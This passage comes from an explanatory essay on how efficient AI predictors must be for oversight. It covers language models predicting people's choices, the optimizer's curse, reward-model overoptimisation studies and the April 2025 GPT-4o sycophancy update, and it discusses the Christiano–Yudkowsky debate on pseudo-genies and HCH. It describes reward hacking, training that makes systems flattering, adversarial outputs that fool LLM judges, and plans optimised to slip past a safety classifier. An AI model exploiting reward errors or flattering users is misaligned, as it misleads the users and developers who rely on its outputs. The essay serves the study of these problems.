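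Dorst asks whether a forecaster was rational, while a claim of efficiency is about whether someone could have foreseen the errors. Finding out afterwards that the forecasts were too high isn't enough to answer either question.

### When the reasoner finds nothing

Suppose Nadia takes a view on 196 answers and her score isn't significantly different from zero. If the forecasts had a five-point error in the direction she named, a sample of this size would detect it only about 29% of the time. The developers should therefore report the range of errors consistent with the data. For example, an average score of exactly zero over 784 answers is compatible with errors of up to about 3.5 points either way.

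Whether Nadia finds an error also depends on how hard she tries and what occurs to her. The developers can test her search by planting an error. For example, they might secretly add ten points to the forecasts for answers that mention a competitor, and see whether she notices. If she misses it, her failure to find anything else means little. If she finds it, they have some evidence that she would have found other errors as large and simple, but no evidence that she would have found more complicated ones.

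Even a large and careful search shows only that this reasoner, with these tools, found nothing. The receptionist might still foresee errors that Nadia can't.

### Language models expect people to be too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can predict people's choices between gambles. A typical problem is a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a 40% chance of 15 dollars. The second option has the higher expected value, 6 dollars (40% of 15), but many people would take the 5. The data covered 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

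Liu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which gamble a participant would choose. When the models reasoned step by step first, they nearly always predicted the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of the problems, although people chose it more often in only about 74%.

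GPT-4-Turbo predicted people best, with a correlation of 0.63 and a mean squared error of 0.16. For each problem it predicted that everyone would choose the same gamble, but people were usually divided. If we assume that it predicted each of the two gambles about equally often, these figures imply a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of about 0.28, which means that the share of people who chose a gamble was on average only about 28 points higher when the model predicted that gamble. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have given an error of roughly 0.05. Replacing the model's predictions with 64% and 36% would have reduced its error from 0.16 to about 0.03.

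This partly reflects a different loss function. If someone asks what one participant will choose, naming the more likely option is a sensible reply, even if it is a poor forecast of the share of participants who choose it. But Liu and colleagues also asked for the share directly and got similar results, so the wording of the question doesn't fully explain them.

The models were inefficient relative to anyone who could calculate expected values and knew how often people ignore them, such as a behavioural economist. They may not have been inefficient relative to ordinary people, because someone who makes the same mistaken assumption about people as the models can't foresee the errors that result from it. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same choices, but they cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others actually were.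 In a second experiment, the models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular item, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's.

We need data on human choices to predict in which problems people will reject the option with the higher expected value. Shrinking the predictions towards 50% can't identify those problems. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had predicted the choices in this dataset with fairly simple machine-learning models, and that a language model trained on it did about as well. The five models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the errors of current models may differ in size.

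### Language models and a panel of economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compares 15 language models with a panel of leading academic economists, who rate their agreement with statements about economic policy on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The dataset contains 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 statements from 2011 to 2026. Gürdal and Torul prompted each model to answer as an expert academic economist and to state its confidence from 1 to 10.

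The models chose the panel's most common answer 45% (Grok 4.1) to 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. Excluding abstentions, they chose "strongly agree" in 0.1% of their responses, compared with 16% for the economists. The models also disagreed or strongly disagreed more often, about 28% of the time compared with 18% for the economists, and were less often uncertain. On average, their answers were about 0.2 points closer than the economists' to the "strongly disagree" end of the five-point scale. Anyone who has seen these figures can therefore predict that the models' answers will on average be too negative.

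Adjusting every answer by 0.2 points would remove the average difference, but it wouldn't show which statements the economists strongly agree with. Gürdal and Torul tried to recover the models' real positions by measuring how similar each explanation they gave was to sample justifications for the five possible answers. This gave "strongly agree" an average probability of 22%, which is too high instead of too low. It also reduced how often the models matched the panel's most common answer, from 65% to 38% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

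All 15 models were also overconfident, if one reads a confidence of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of matching the panel. GPT-5.2 was too confident by about 4 points, the economists by about 5, and Grok 4.1 by 39. A regression of accuracy on stated confidence shows which models a simple correction would help. For Grok 4, the slope was 1.18 and the average excess was 18 points, so subtracting 18 points would leave a fairly useful forecast. For Claude 3 Haiku, the slope was 0.13 and not distinguishable from zero, so one could do no better than ignore its stated confidence and put the chance at 57% every time, which is how often it was right.

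The models were most overconfident on statements that divided the economists, particularly in finance and macroeconomics. Their accuracy fell sharply on these statements while their confidence remained high. They were therefore inefficient relative to someone who knows which questions economists argue about.

The prompt asked each model for its own judgement as an economist, not for a prediction of the panel's, so a mismatch may be a disagreement rather than a forecasting error. The prompt also didn't say what a confidence of 8 meant. Because the panel's results are public, the models may have seen many of them in training. Gürdal and Torul checked two older models for signs of this by comparing statements from just before and just after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale at the cutoff, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't change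 significantly.

The large dataset also reveals some small errors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched American economists 3.2 points more often than European ones. Detecting such a difference reliably would take more than 7,000 responses, even if they were split equally between the two groups. A firm that used the model to predict a European panel could expect slightly worse predictions, but could not foresee in which direction they would be wrong.

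Averaging several models would probably not remove the errors they share. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69% of the statements, and two economists to 39%. On the most contested statements, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

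## Using predictions to choose between options

A test on randomly drawn answers measures how accurate a predictor's forecasts are for typical answers, but a firm will often want to use the predictor to pick the best ones. Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts of a reply to a customer. The predictor estimates the mark Omar would give each draft, and the firm sends the draft with the highest estimate. That estimate will tend to be too high, even if nobody could have predicted which drafts the predictor would overrate.

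### The optimizer's curse

Let a draft's true value be Omar's mark minus his usual mark, scaled so that true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus noise, an independent error with the same mean and variance. If we pick a draft before seeing any estimates, say number 17, its estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

The estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so they are √2 times as spread out as the true values. For 100 draws from a standard bell curve, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average distance of 5.015 between the highest and the lowest, which puts the highest about 2.51 above the mean. The highest of the 100 estimates averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Value and noise have the same variance, so each contributes half of that average, and the chosen draft's true value averages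 only about 1.77.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $v_i$ for its estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the one that is really best. No option is better than $m$, so $\mu_m \geq \mu_k$. No option has a higher estimate than $k$, so $v_k \geq v_m$. Together these give

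$$v_k - \mu_k \;\geq\; v_m - \mu_m,$$

which means that the chosen option is overestimated by at least as much as the best one. The right-hand side averages zero, since the noise has no influence on which option is really best. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever the noise might lead to the wrong choice.

With three equally good options and the same noise, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the noise then determines the choice less often. If the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for this case, but their simulation results contained an error, and they published corrected figures in 2007.

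Choosing the draft with the highest estimate is still sensible, because that draft is worth 1.77, while a random one would be worth 0 on average. Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of what the decision will achieve is too optimistic, though the decision itself need not be bad. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

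### Estimates that survive selection

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average among drafts with the same true value. Hubáček and Šír assumed this property, which is weaker than efficiency, for prices. But the estimates are not efficient relative to someone who sees them. Drafts with an estimate of 3.55 have an average true value of about 1.77, and anyone who knows the two variances can work this out.

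The remedy is to multiply each estimate by the share of its variance that comes from the true values:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{value}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{1}{1+1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is a Bayesian adjustment, which combines an estimate with prior knowledge of typical values. The highest halved estimate averages 1.77, which matches the chosen draft's true value. Smith and Winkler call such adjustments "disciplined skepticism" and recommend them.

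Halving every estimate doesn't change which draft ranks first. But if some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking each one according to its noise can also improve the choice. An estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks only to 1, so the firm should send the draft with the estimate of 2.

More generally, let $P_1, \dots, P_n$ be the predictions for $n$ options and $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ the outcomes. Suppose the predictor is efficient relative to someone who sees all the predictions and nothing else, so that $E(Y_i \mid P_1, \dots, P_n) = P_i$ for every option. If the choice $k$ depends only on the predictions, then

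$$E(Y_k - P_k) = 0.$$

Once we know all the predictions, we know which option will be chosen, and its error averages zero like every other option's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument in one of its proofs. If a reward model's scores are the best estimates that its training data allow, and the chooser knows nothing more about the true rewards, selection creates no overestimate on average.

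Even a perfectly calibrated predictor can overestimate the option it ranks highest. Suppose some customers' questions are easier to answer well than others, and each question's ease adds the same amount to the true value of all 100 of its drafts. This amount also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across questions. The true values then have a total variance of 2 and the noise has a variance of 1, so a predictor that considers each draft separately should multiply its estimate by two thirds. The resulting estimates are perfectly calibrated over many questions, but the highest of the 100 for each question averages 2.36, while that draft's true value still averages 1.77.

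The predictor's estimate for each draft doesn't take into account the other 99 estimates, which also carry information about the question. Someone who sees all of them can tell that the question is easy if most are high. If one draft's estimate is far above the others, it is probably that high partly by luck, so they should halve its distance from the average of the set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a similar adjustment by Smith and Winkler, which pulls each estimate towards a mixture of the overall mean and the average of the estimates. A developer who wants to use a predictor to choose between drafts for the same question should therefore test it on sets of drafts like these, because a calibration check that pools drafts from many questions would miss this error.

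The adjustment also requires the right variances. If the firm in the original example believes that the true values have a variance of 4 when it is actually 1, it will multiply the estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.84 from a draft worth 1.77.

### A chooser who knows what the predictor overrates

Suppose the predictor correctly halves its estimates, and all the noise in them comes from how enthusiastic a draft sounds, which doesn't matter to Omar. A manager who sees only the estimates can't tell which ones are too high or too low. But a writer who knows that enthusiasm raises the estimates can submit the most enthusiastic of the 100 drafts, whatever its quality. On average, that draft's estimate will be 1.25 and its true value will be 0.

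The writer could also add two units of enthusiasm to every draft, which would raise each halved estimate by one without changing the draft's true value. The highest estimate would then average 2.77, but the draft with that estimate would still be worth 1.77 on average.

An AI system trained to score well with the predictor is in the writer's position. It writes answers, the predictor scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Training reinforces answers that score well because of the predictor's errors as well as answers that are really better, even if the system has no beliefs about the predictor and can't tell the two apart.

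For example, suppose 10% of the system's answers initially open with a compliment. The forecasts are 18 percentage points too high for these answers and 2 points too low for the rest, so they are right on average. If training leads the system to open every answer with a compliment, the forecasts will be 18 points too high on average, although the predictor hasn't changed.

In general, if $E_0$ is an average over the answers that the system writes before training and $E_\pi$ is an average over those it writes afterwards, then

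$$E_\pi(P - Y) = E_0[\,w(x)\,(P - Y)\,],$$

where $w(x)$ is how many times as likely the trained system is to write answer $x$. In the example, $w$ is 10 for answers that open with a compliment and 0 for the others, which gives 0.1 × 10 × 18 = 18 points. This resembles the earlier condition for a reasoner who can use only certain rules. Here, each system that training could produce acts as a rule that gives some answers more weight than others. To rely on the scores after training, the developers need the predictor to be efficient relative to that whole class of rules. The reasoner that matters is therefore the system in training, even if every human finds the predictor efficient.

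The human candidates for reference reasoner might all miss the error about compliments, especially if only one answer in 10,000 contains a compliment. They would have to think of checking compliments and then collect enough of Omar's verdicts to test the idea. Training can find the error without his verdicts, because it searches for high scores and can try a huge number of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. Even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people have made, optimisation can concentrate on the outputs that the model scores much too highly.

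But some errors that humans can foresee do little harm here. The receptionist may know that Omar slept badly and will be strict today, but the system can't exploit this if it knows nothing about his sleep and gets its scores from the predictor.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased human comparisons produce a biased reward model, and how training against that model makes a system more flattering. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether the system becomes more or less flattering depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's views and the learned reward before optimisation. If agreeable answers already tend to get higher scores, optimisation will make the system more agreeable. Developers can check for this before training, but they also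 need to compare the scores with Omar's verdicts, because he may really prefer some of those answers.

The weighted average covers only answers that the system had some chance of writing before training. If training leads it to write answers of an entirely new kind, tests on its old answers can't show how well the predictor scores the new ones.

### What happens to the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can optimise a reward model's score before the true score falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then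 optimised language models to score highly on a proxy.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method moves the distribution of answers from the original model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For best-of-$n$, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

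With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and the original model has a score of zero. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at half the distance $d$ at which it returns to zero, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of its own such distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL to achieve similar results.

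Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The optimizer's curse can't explain the fall. If the noise is independent and bell-shaped, the expected true score's distance above the mean is a fixed fraction of the proxy score's distance, such as the half in the earlier example. More optimisation then always raises the expected true score, though by less than it raises the proxy score.

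The best-of-$n$ result is particularly informative because that method uses only the proxy's scores. If the proxy had been efficient relative to someone who could see all the scores for a question, selecting the highest-scoring answer would not have led to an overestimate, and the gold score could not have fallen. So someone with a large enough record of the highest-scoring answers could have predicted that their scores were too high. Gao and colleagues recalibrated each proxy only by rescaling all its scores together, which can't correct an error specific to the highest ones.

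Later experiments mostly found the same pattern under new conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested larger models and better-designed rewards. Both reduced reward hacking (exploiting a reward's errors), but neither eliminated it. The paper's measure of reward hacking was lowest, at 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters.

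Aouad and colleagues added a law for how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

They model the task as choosing among independent draws from a bell curve, as in the example of the 100 drafts. They assume the reward model's scores are the best possible estimates from the data, so raising $K$ beyond some point brings no further gain but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a reward model with worse estimates.

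They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

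In all of these gold-model experiments, the gold score is right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that in practice people's labels may also differ from what they really want, which their set-up can't capture. They also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their laws might not hold for systems that could. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained systems against language models that reason before they score an answer. The systems scored well even with the gold-standard judge by writing adversarial outputs, so a graph of the gold score would not have revealed the problem. These outputs also scored highly on a widely used benchmark.

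### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

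OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post doesn't report how much each change contributed.

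Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

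The new reward may have predicted users' clicks fairly accurately. If so, in the terms used for Omar's verdicts, the problem was in $J - T$, the difference between the judgement and what OpenAI wanted it to stand for. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The user trial couldn't reveal this because it measured much the same kind of approval that the system had learned to win. The expert testers judged by a different standard and noticed something, though they couldn't say exactly what.

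OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and trials with users look good.

### Which errors the remedies remove

Limiting optimisation gives the system less opportunity to exploit prediction errors, but doesn't correct them. If the firm chooses from 10 drafts instead of 100, the highest raw estimate averages 2.18 and the true value of that draft averages 1.09. The overestimate falls from 1.77 to 1.09, but the true value of the chosen draft falls by the same amount. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though they note that the result may depend on their settings.

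A KL limit also does little to stop a system from exploiting an error when doing so requires only a small divergence. If 10% of the original answers open with a compliment, a system can open all of them with one at a divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which is about the same divergence as choosing the best of 26 answers. Gao and colleagues similarly note that small, well-targeted changes can alter a system's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

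An ensemble combines several reward models. If four models have independent noise, averaging their estimates reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25. The highest of the 100 averages is then about 2.80 and its true value about 2.24, so the firm gets a better draft and a smaller disappointment. But if all four models overrate enthusiasm equally, averaging doesn't reduce that error. The firm can also use the lowest of the four estimates, so that a draft scores well only if every model rates it highly. This protects against an overestimate that only some of the models make, but for a typical draft with independent noise, the lowest estimate will be about one unit too low.

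Of these remedies, only fresh judgements can detect an error that all the reward models share and nobody has thought of. After the predictor has chosen the drafts, the firm asks Omar to mark a random sample of them without seeing the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a second, independent, unbiased estimate of the chosen option is right on average, because it played no part in the choice. If the firm then tests ten systems in this way and picks the one with the highest marks, it has used those marks to choose, so it needs a new set of marks to find out how good that system is.

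Fresh judgements can also improve the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected comparisons of the latest system's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the system again. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did much better than those trained on other selections of the data. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four.

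This fits a prediction that Gao and colleagues derived from their reinforcement learning curve. If the constants stay the same and each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Fresh data thus reduce the damage from answers the earlier reward model had never seen, but they don't affect the losses contained in $\alpha$. Those losses include the optimizer's curse, so the developers still need to shrink the estimates.

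If Omar himself marks flattering answers too generously, the firm can't detect this by collecting new judgements from him. It then needs a check that doesn't depend on his first impression, such as whether the customer's problem was solved or what Omar concludes after studying the manual for an hour.

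## Working out how much efficiency an oversight proposal needs

The efficiency a predictor needs depends on what an oversight proposal uses it for. If the predictor only decides which answers Omar reads first, an error of ten percentage points wastes a little of his time. The same error could do serious damage if an AI system acts on predictions of his instructions and hardly ever asks him.

### Predicting a person's instructions

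In 2015, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how far an AI system could rely on predicting its user. They started from the idea of a genie, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the kind of AI described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. A genie carries out a series of limited orders, such as making a burrito, and can ask the user questions before and during each task. The user has to work out which orders will be good in the long run.

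Christiano thought the user would become a bottleneck. Making one long-term decision well may require help from other AI systems, which need instructions of their own. If each decision leads to ten smaller ones, the user faces 100,000 questions after five levels.

He therefore proposed turning the genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would have consulted the user, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the user's response and acts on that prediction. If it consults Omar one time in a thousand, he has to answer about 100 of the 100,000 questions.

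Christiano made two claims about this system.

- **The weak claim.** The pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too.
- **The strong claim.** If the user behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems "obviously and badly wrong" or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too.

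The weak claim is nearly true by definition, because a pseudo-genie whose predictions are all correct receives the same responses as the genie. But it offers little reassurance, since even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong, as Christiano acknowledged. Efficiency isn't enough for the weak claim, because an efficient predictor can still make large errors. The strong claim requires less, since the predictor has to avoid, roughly, only the large errors that a sensible person would notice.

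Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, with some exceptions. If the system predicts Omar's first 99 responses and then consults him about the hundredth question, he may respond differently than he would have if he had seen the other 99. The system's messages to him might also change in ways that give it new opportunities to optimise his responses. Finally, the weak claim holds only if mindcrime doesn't count as a catastrophe. Mindcrime is Yudkowsky's term for the harm a system might do by simulating a person in so much detail that the simulation can suffer.

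His main reservation about the strong claim was that the user has to be the one who decides what is obviously wrong. His example of the ten barrels shows that a prediction can be reasonable given the data and still appal the person it is about. The reference reasoner for a pseudo-genie is therefore the user looking at the actual case, which is a more demanding standard than an outsider who has studied the user's past instructions.

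A series of predictions can also be wrong overall even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a genie has Omar check a plan from ten angles, and each check has a 40% chance of catching a certain flaw. He will most likely miss the flaw on any given check, but if the checks are independent, he has a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely because people's misses tend to be correlated, so the original genie would probably fail somewhere as well. He worried more about small errors that accumulate over many rounds, such as a model of Omar always leaving out an objection that he would raise 1% of the time.

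Christiano himself added an exception for the case where the system comes to believe that it is in a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user. Its predictions could then be badly wrong about the real user, even if it understood people very well. He set this problem aside for the rest of the discussion.

### How good the predictions would be, and how much it matters

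Yudkowsky expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict their users reliably at the most critical moments. Some would be designed that way. A "behaviourist genie" models human minds only in very limited ways, partly because, as Arbital explains, a system with realistic models of people could manipulate them. While such a genie might be efficient about materials and machines relative to all of humanity, it might be inefficient about people relative to almost anyone.

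Yudkowsky preferred a genie that tries to have few side effects and reports the large ones it expects, so that the user can check them. Such a genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of burrito-making AI. He gave a probability of more than 50% that a system that decides for itself what is good in the long run would be much harder to build.

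Christiano doubted that a genie could avoid predicting its user, because it can't avoid harm without knowing what the user would consider harmful. An Arbital comment illustrates the alternative with an order to paint all the cars pink. The system takes the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. If people reject plans with huge side effects, the system can learn to avoid such plans the same way it learns anything else.

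Christiano also expected the predictions to contain errors, but he didn't think most of them would be disastrous. He feared a system that intelligently pursues goals nobody wants. A system that misunderstands its user but is still trying to do what the user wants will do some regrettable things for a while, much as it might misjudge the strength of a bridge. His example of a disastrous error was predicting that he would issue instructions that foreseeably kill him. Outside exceptional circumstances, that would require a gross misunderstanding of people. He considered one person's ability to predict another "complete overkill" for avoiding such errors.

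When Christiano asked whether a pseudo-genie would still predict such instructions, Yudkowsky answered yes. He thought early systems might predict people badly, but he doubted that every fatal outcome from later systems would involve a prediction error. A system that searches for proposals its user would approve might find one that the user would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. The system would have predicted the approval correctly. The error would be the user's ($J - T$, in the terms used for Omar), so an efficient predictor wouldn't prevent it.

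Christiano replied that he was assuming a genie that already worked safely with a person involved, and arguing only that one could then remove most of that involvement. He described this as about one step in ten of his approach. His reply answers the objection as it applies to the two claims, because the genie would have the same flaw, but it leaves open whether a genie that relies on its user's approval would be safe.

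He also suggested training a classifier to recognise instructions that the user would have at least a 1% chance of strongly objecting to. He thought it could catch most of the instructions the user would really object to, provided that nobody optimised plans to get past it. The experiments on reward models show that this condition is easy to violate by accident.

Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, gives a more cautious assessment, describing an approach based on a very powerful predictor as promising but unsatisfying, mainly because it needs such a powerful predictor. The approach's main advantage is that developers can train and test the predictor directly on the predictions that matter. It also assumes that training errors are very small or come mostly at the beginning, or that no small set of decisions is critical. If one of Omar's 100,000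 decisions matters more than all the others and the system consults him one time in a thousand, it has a 99.9% chance of acting on a prediction for that decision.

Later evidence gives each of them some support. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested made large errors in predicting people's choices between gambles, which a behavioural economist could have foreseen. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a system can be generally capable and still have gaps in its understanding of people. But the models predicted that people would be more sensible with money than they are, which is very different from the kind of error that would lead a pseudo-genie to kill its user.

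### Efficiency relative to a college graduate

A commenter on Arbital says that the hard problems often concern systems not yet efficient about human behaviour. This is probably Christiano, since the comment refers to the writer's own discussions of AI safety with Yudkowsky. The commenter complains that Yudkowsky switches between seeing the danger in extremely powerful systems and seeing most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter recommends designing control methods that work across a wide range of abilities.

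The proposal to assume efficiency relative to an average college graduate is probably also his. The comment says that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that the two writers often disagree because one of them is willing to make such an assumption. The assumption can help because a system that understands people at least as well as a graduate does will not make crude mistakes about its user that a graduate could point out.

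Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply on Arbital, says that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough cognitive power. He adds that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant to the discussion, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This is a good reason to expect efficiency in some domain, but not to expect efficiency about people, which the pseudo-genie needs and a behaviourist genie would lack by design.

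The graduate standard covers errors such as predicting that the user wants to die, but not errors about an obscure point of tax law or which principle Omar holds about late refunds. Anyone who wants to use it for a pseudo-genie must therefore argue that every catastrophic error would be obvious to a graduate. Christiano believed something close to this, while Yudkowsky compared the problem to a space shuttle, which one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy.

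Arbital's *The steering problem* uses a person as the standard instead. It asks whether someone with access to human-level abilities, but no knowledge of how they work inside, could write a program as useful as Hugh, a well-motivated human with those abilities and a reasonably powerful computer. A system that assigns probabilities to statements is "Hugh-level" if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's.

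This is a weaker condition than efficiency relative to Hugh, because it compares the system's judgements with the ones he would make alone, not with the ones he could make after seeing the system's. Helen's colleague was much worse than the model at predicting her marks, but he could still foresee the model's errors. The weaker condition may be enough for a system that replaces Hugh entirely. If Hugh stays involved and can correct the system, its efficiency relative to him determines whether his corrections are worth the effort.

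### Predicting a person who consults copies

Suppose Omar has to judge whether a new refund policy is fair. He can ask copies of himself questions, such as whether the policy is legal or which customers it would hurt, and each copy can consult further copies before answering. This is Christiano's idealised procedure HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is one way to define what Omar would conclude with a great deal of help from people who share his values.

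Nobody can run this procedure with real people, so an AI system would have to predict the result. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, analysed how good a prediction one could reasonably expect. She began with the simpler task of predicting one person's answer to one question. Her method combines untrusted programs, called "experts".

1. Each expert gives probabilities for the possible answers to a new question.
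2. If the experts that are still credible roughly agree, the learner outputs a prediction.
3. If they disagree too much, the learner asks the person and uses the answer to judge which experts remain credible.

Taylor assumed that one expert is correct, meaning that its probabilities accurately describe the person. Let $Q_i$ be the learner's prediction for question $i$ and $P_k$ the correct expert. With high probability, every prediction that the learner outputs then satisfies

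$$\lVert Q_i - P_k(Y_i \mid \text{data so far}) \rVert_1 < \varepsilon,$$

where $Y_i$ is the person's answer. The left-hand side adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities over all possible answers. With $K$ experts, the number of questions that the learner has to ask is at most about $K/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

With 20 experts and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to 2,000 questions, or about 67 hours of Omar's time at two minutes each. A tolerance of 0.01 requires 200,000 questions, or more than three working years of his time. Developers would search for questions that make the learner ask, and stop the training when they could find no more.

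The resulting predictor is approximately efficient relative to its own experts. If one of them is right, none of them can improve the predictions by much. But if no expert allows for Omar making an exception for a bereaved customer, they may all predict the same wrong answer, and the learner won't ask.

Taylor also described an idea of Christiano's for avoiding rare, bad predictions. For each possible answer, the learner takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives it, then scales these probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose one expert gives "approve" 90%, "reject" 10% and "insult the customer" 0%, and another gives them 85%, 10% and 5%. The lowest values are 85%, 10% and 0%, which scale to about 89%, 11% and 0%, so one expert alone can't make the system imitate an Omar who insults customers.

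Taylor later came to think the basic picture was "pretty sketchy". She worried about the number of questions required and about the assumption that one expert is right. Such an expert would have to draw the best possible conclusions from its information, which no reasoner with limited computing power can do. An adversarial expert might then put all its effort into a few kinds of question and predict those better than anyone else. If the learner used those questions to decide which experts are credible, it would discard the honest ones and follow the adversarial expert on every question. Taylor didn't know what kind of analysis could restore the guarantee.

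Multicalibration doesn't need any expert to be right, but it covers only the groups on the auditor's list. Taylor wanted accurate predictions for any question.

### Why efficiency on single answers isn't enough

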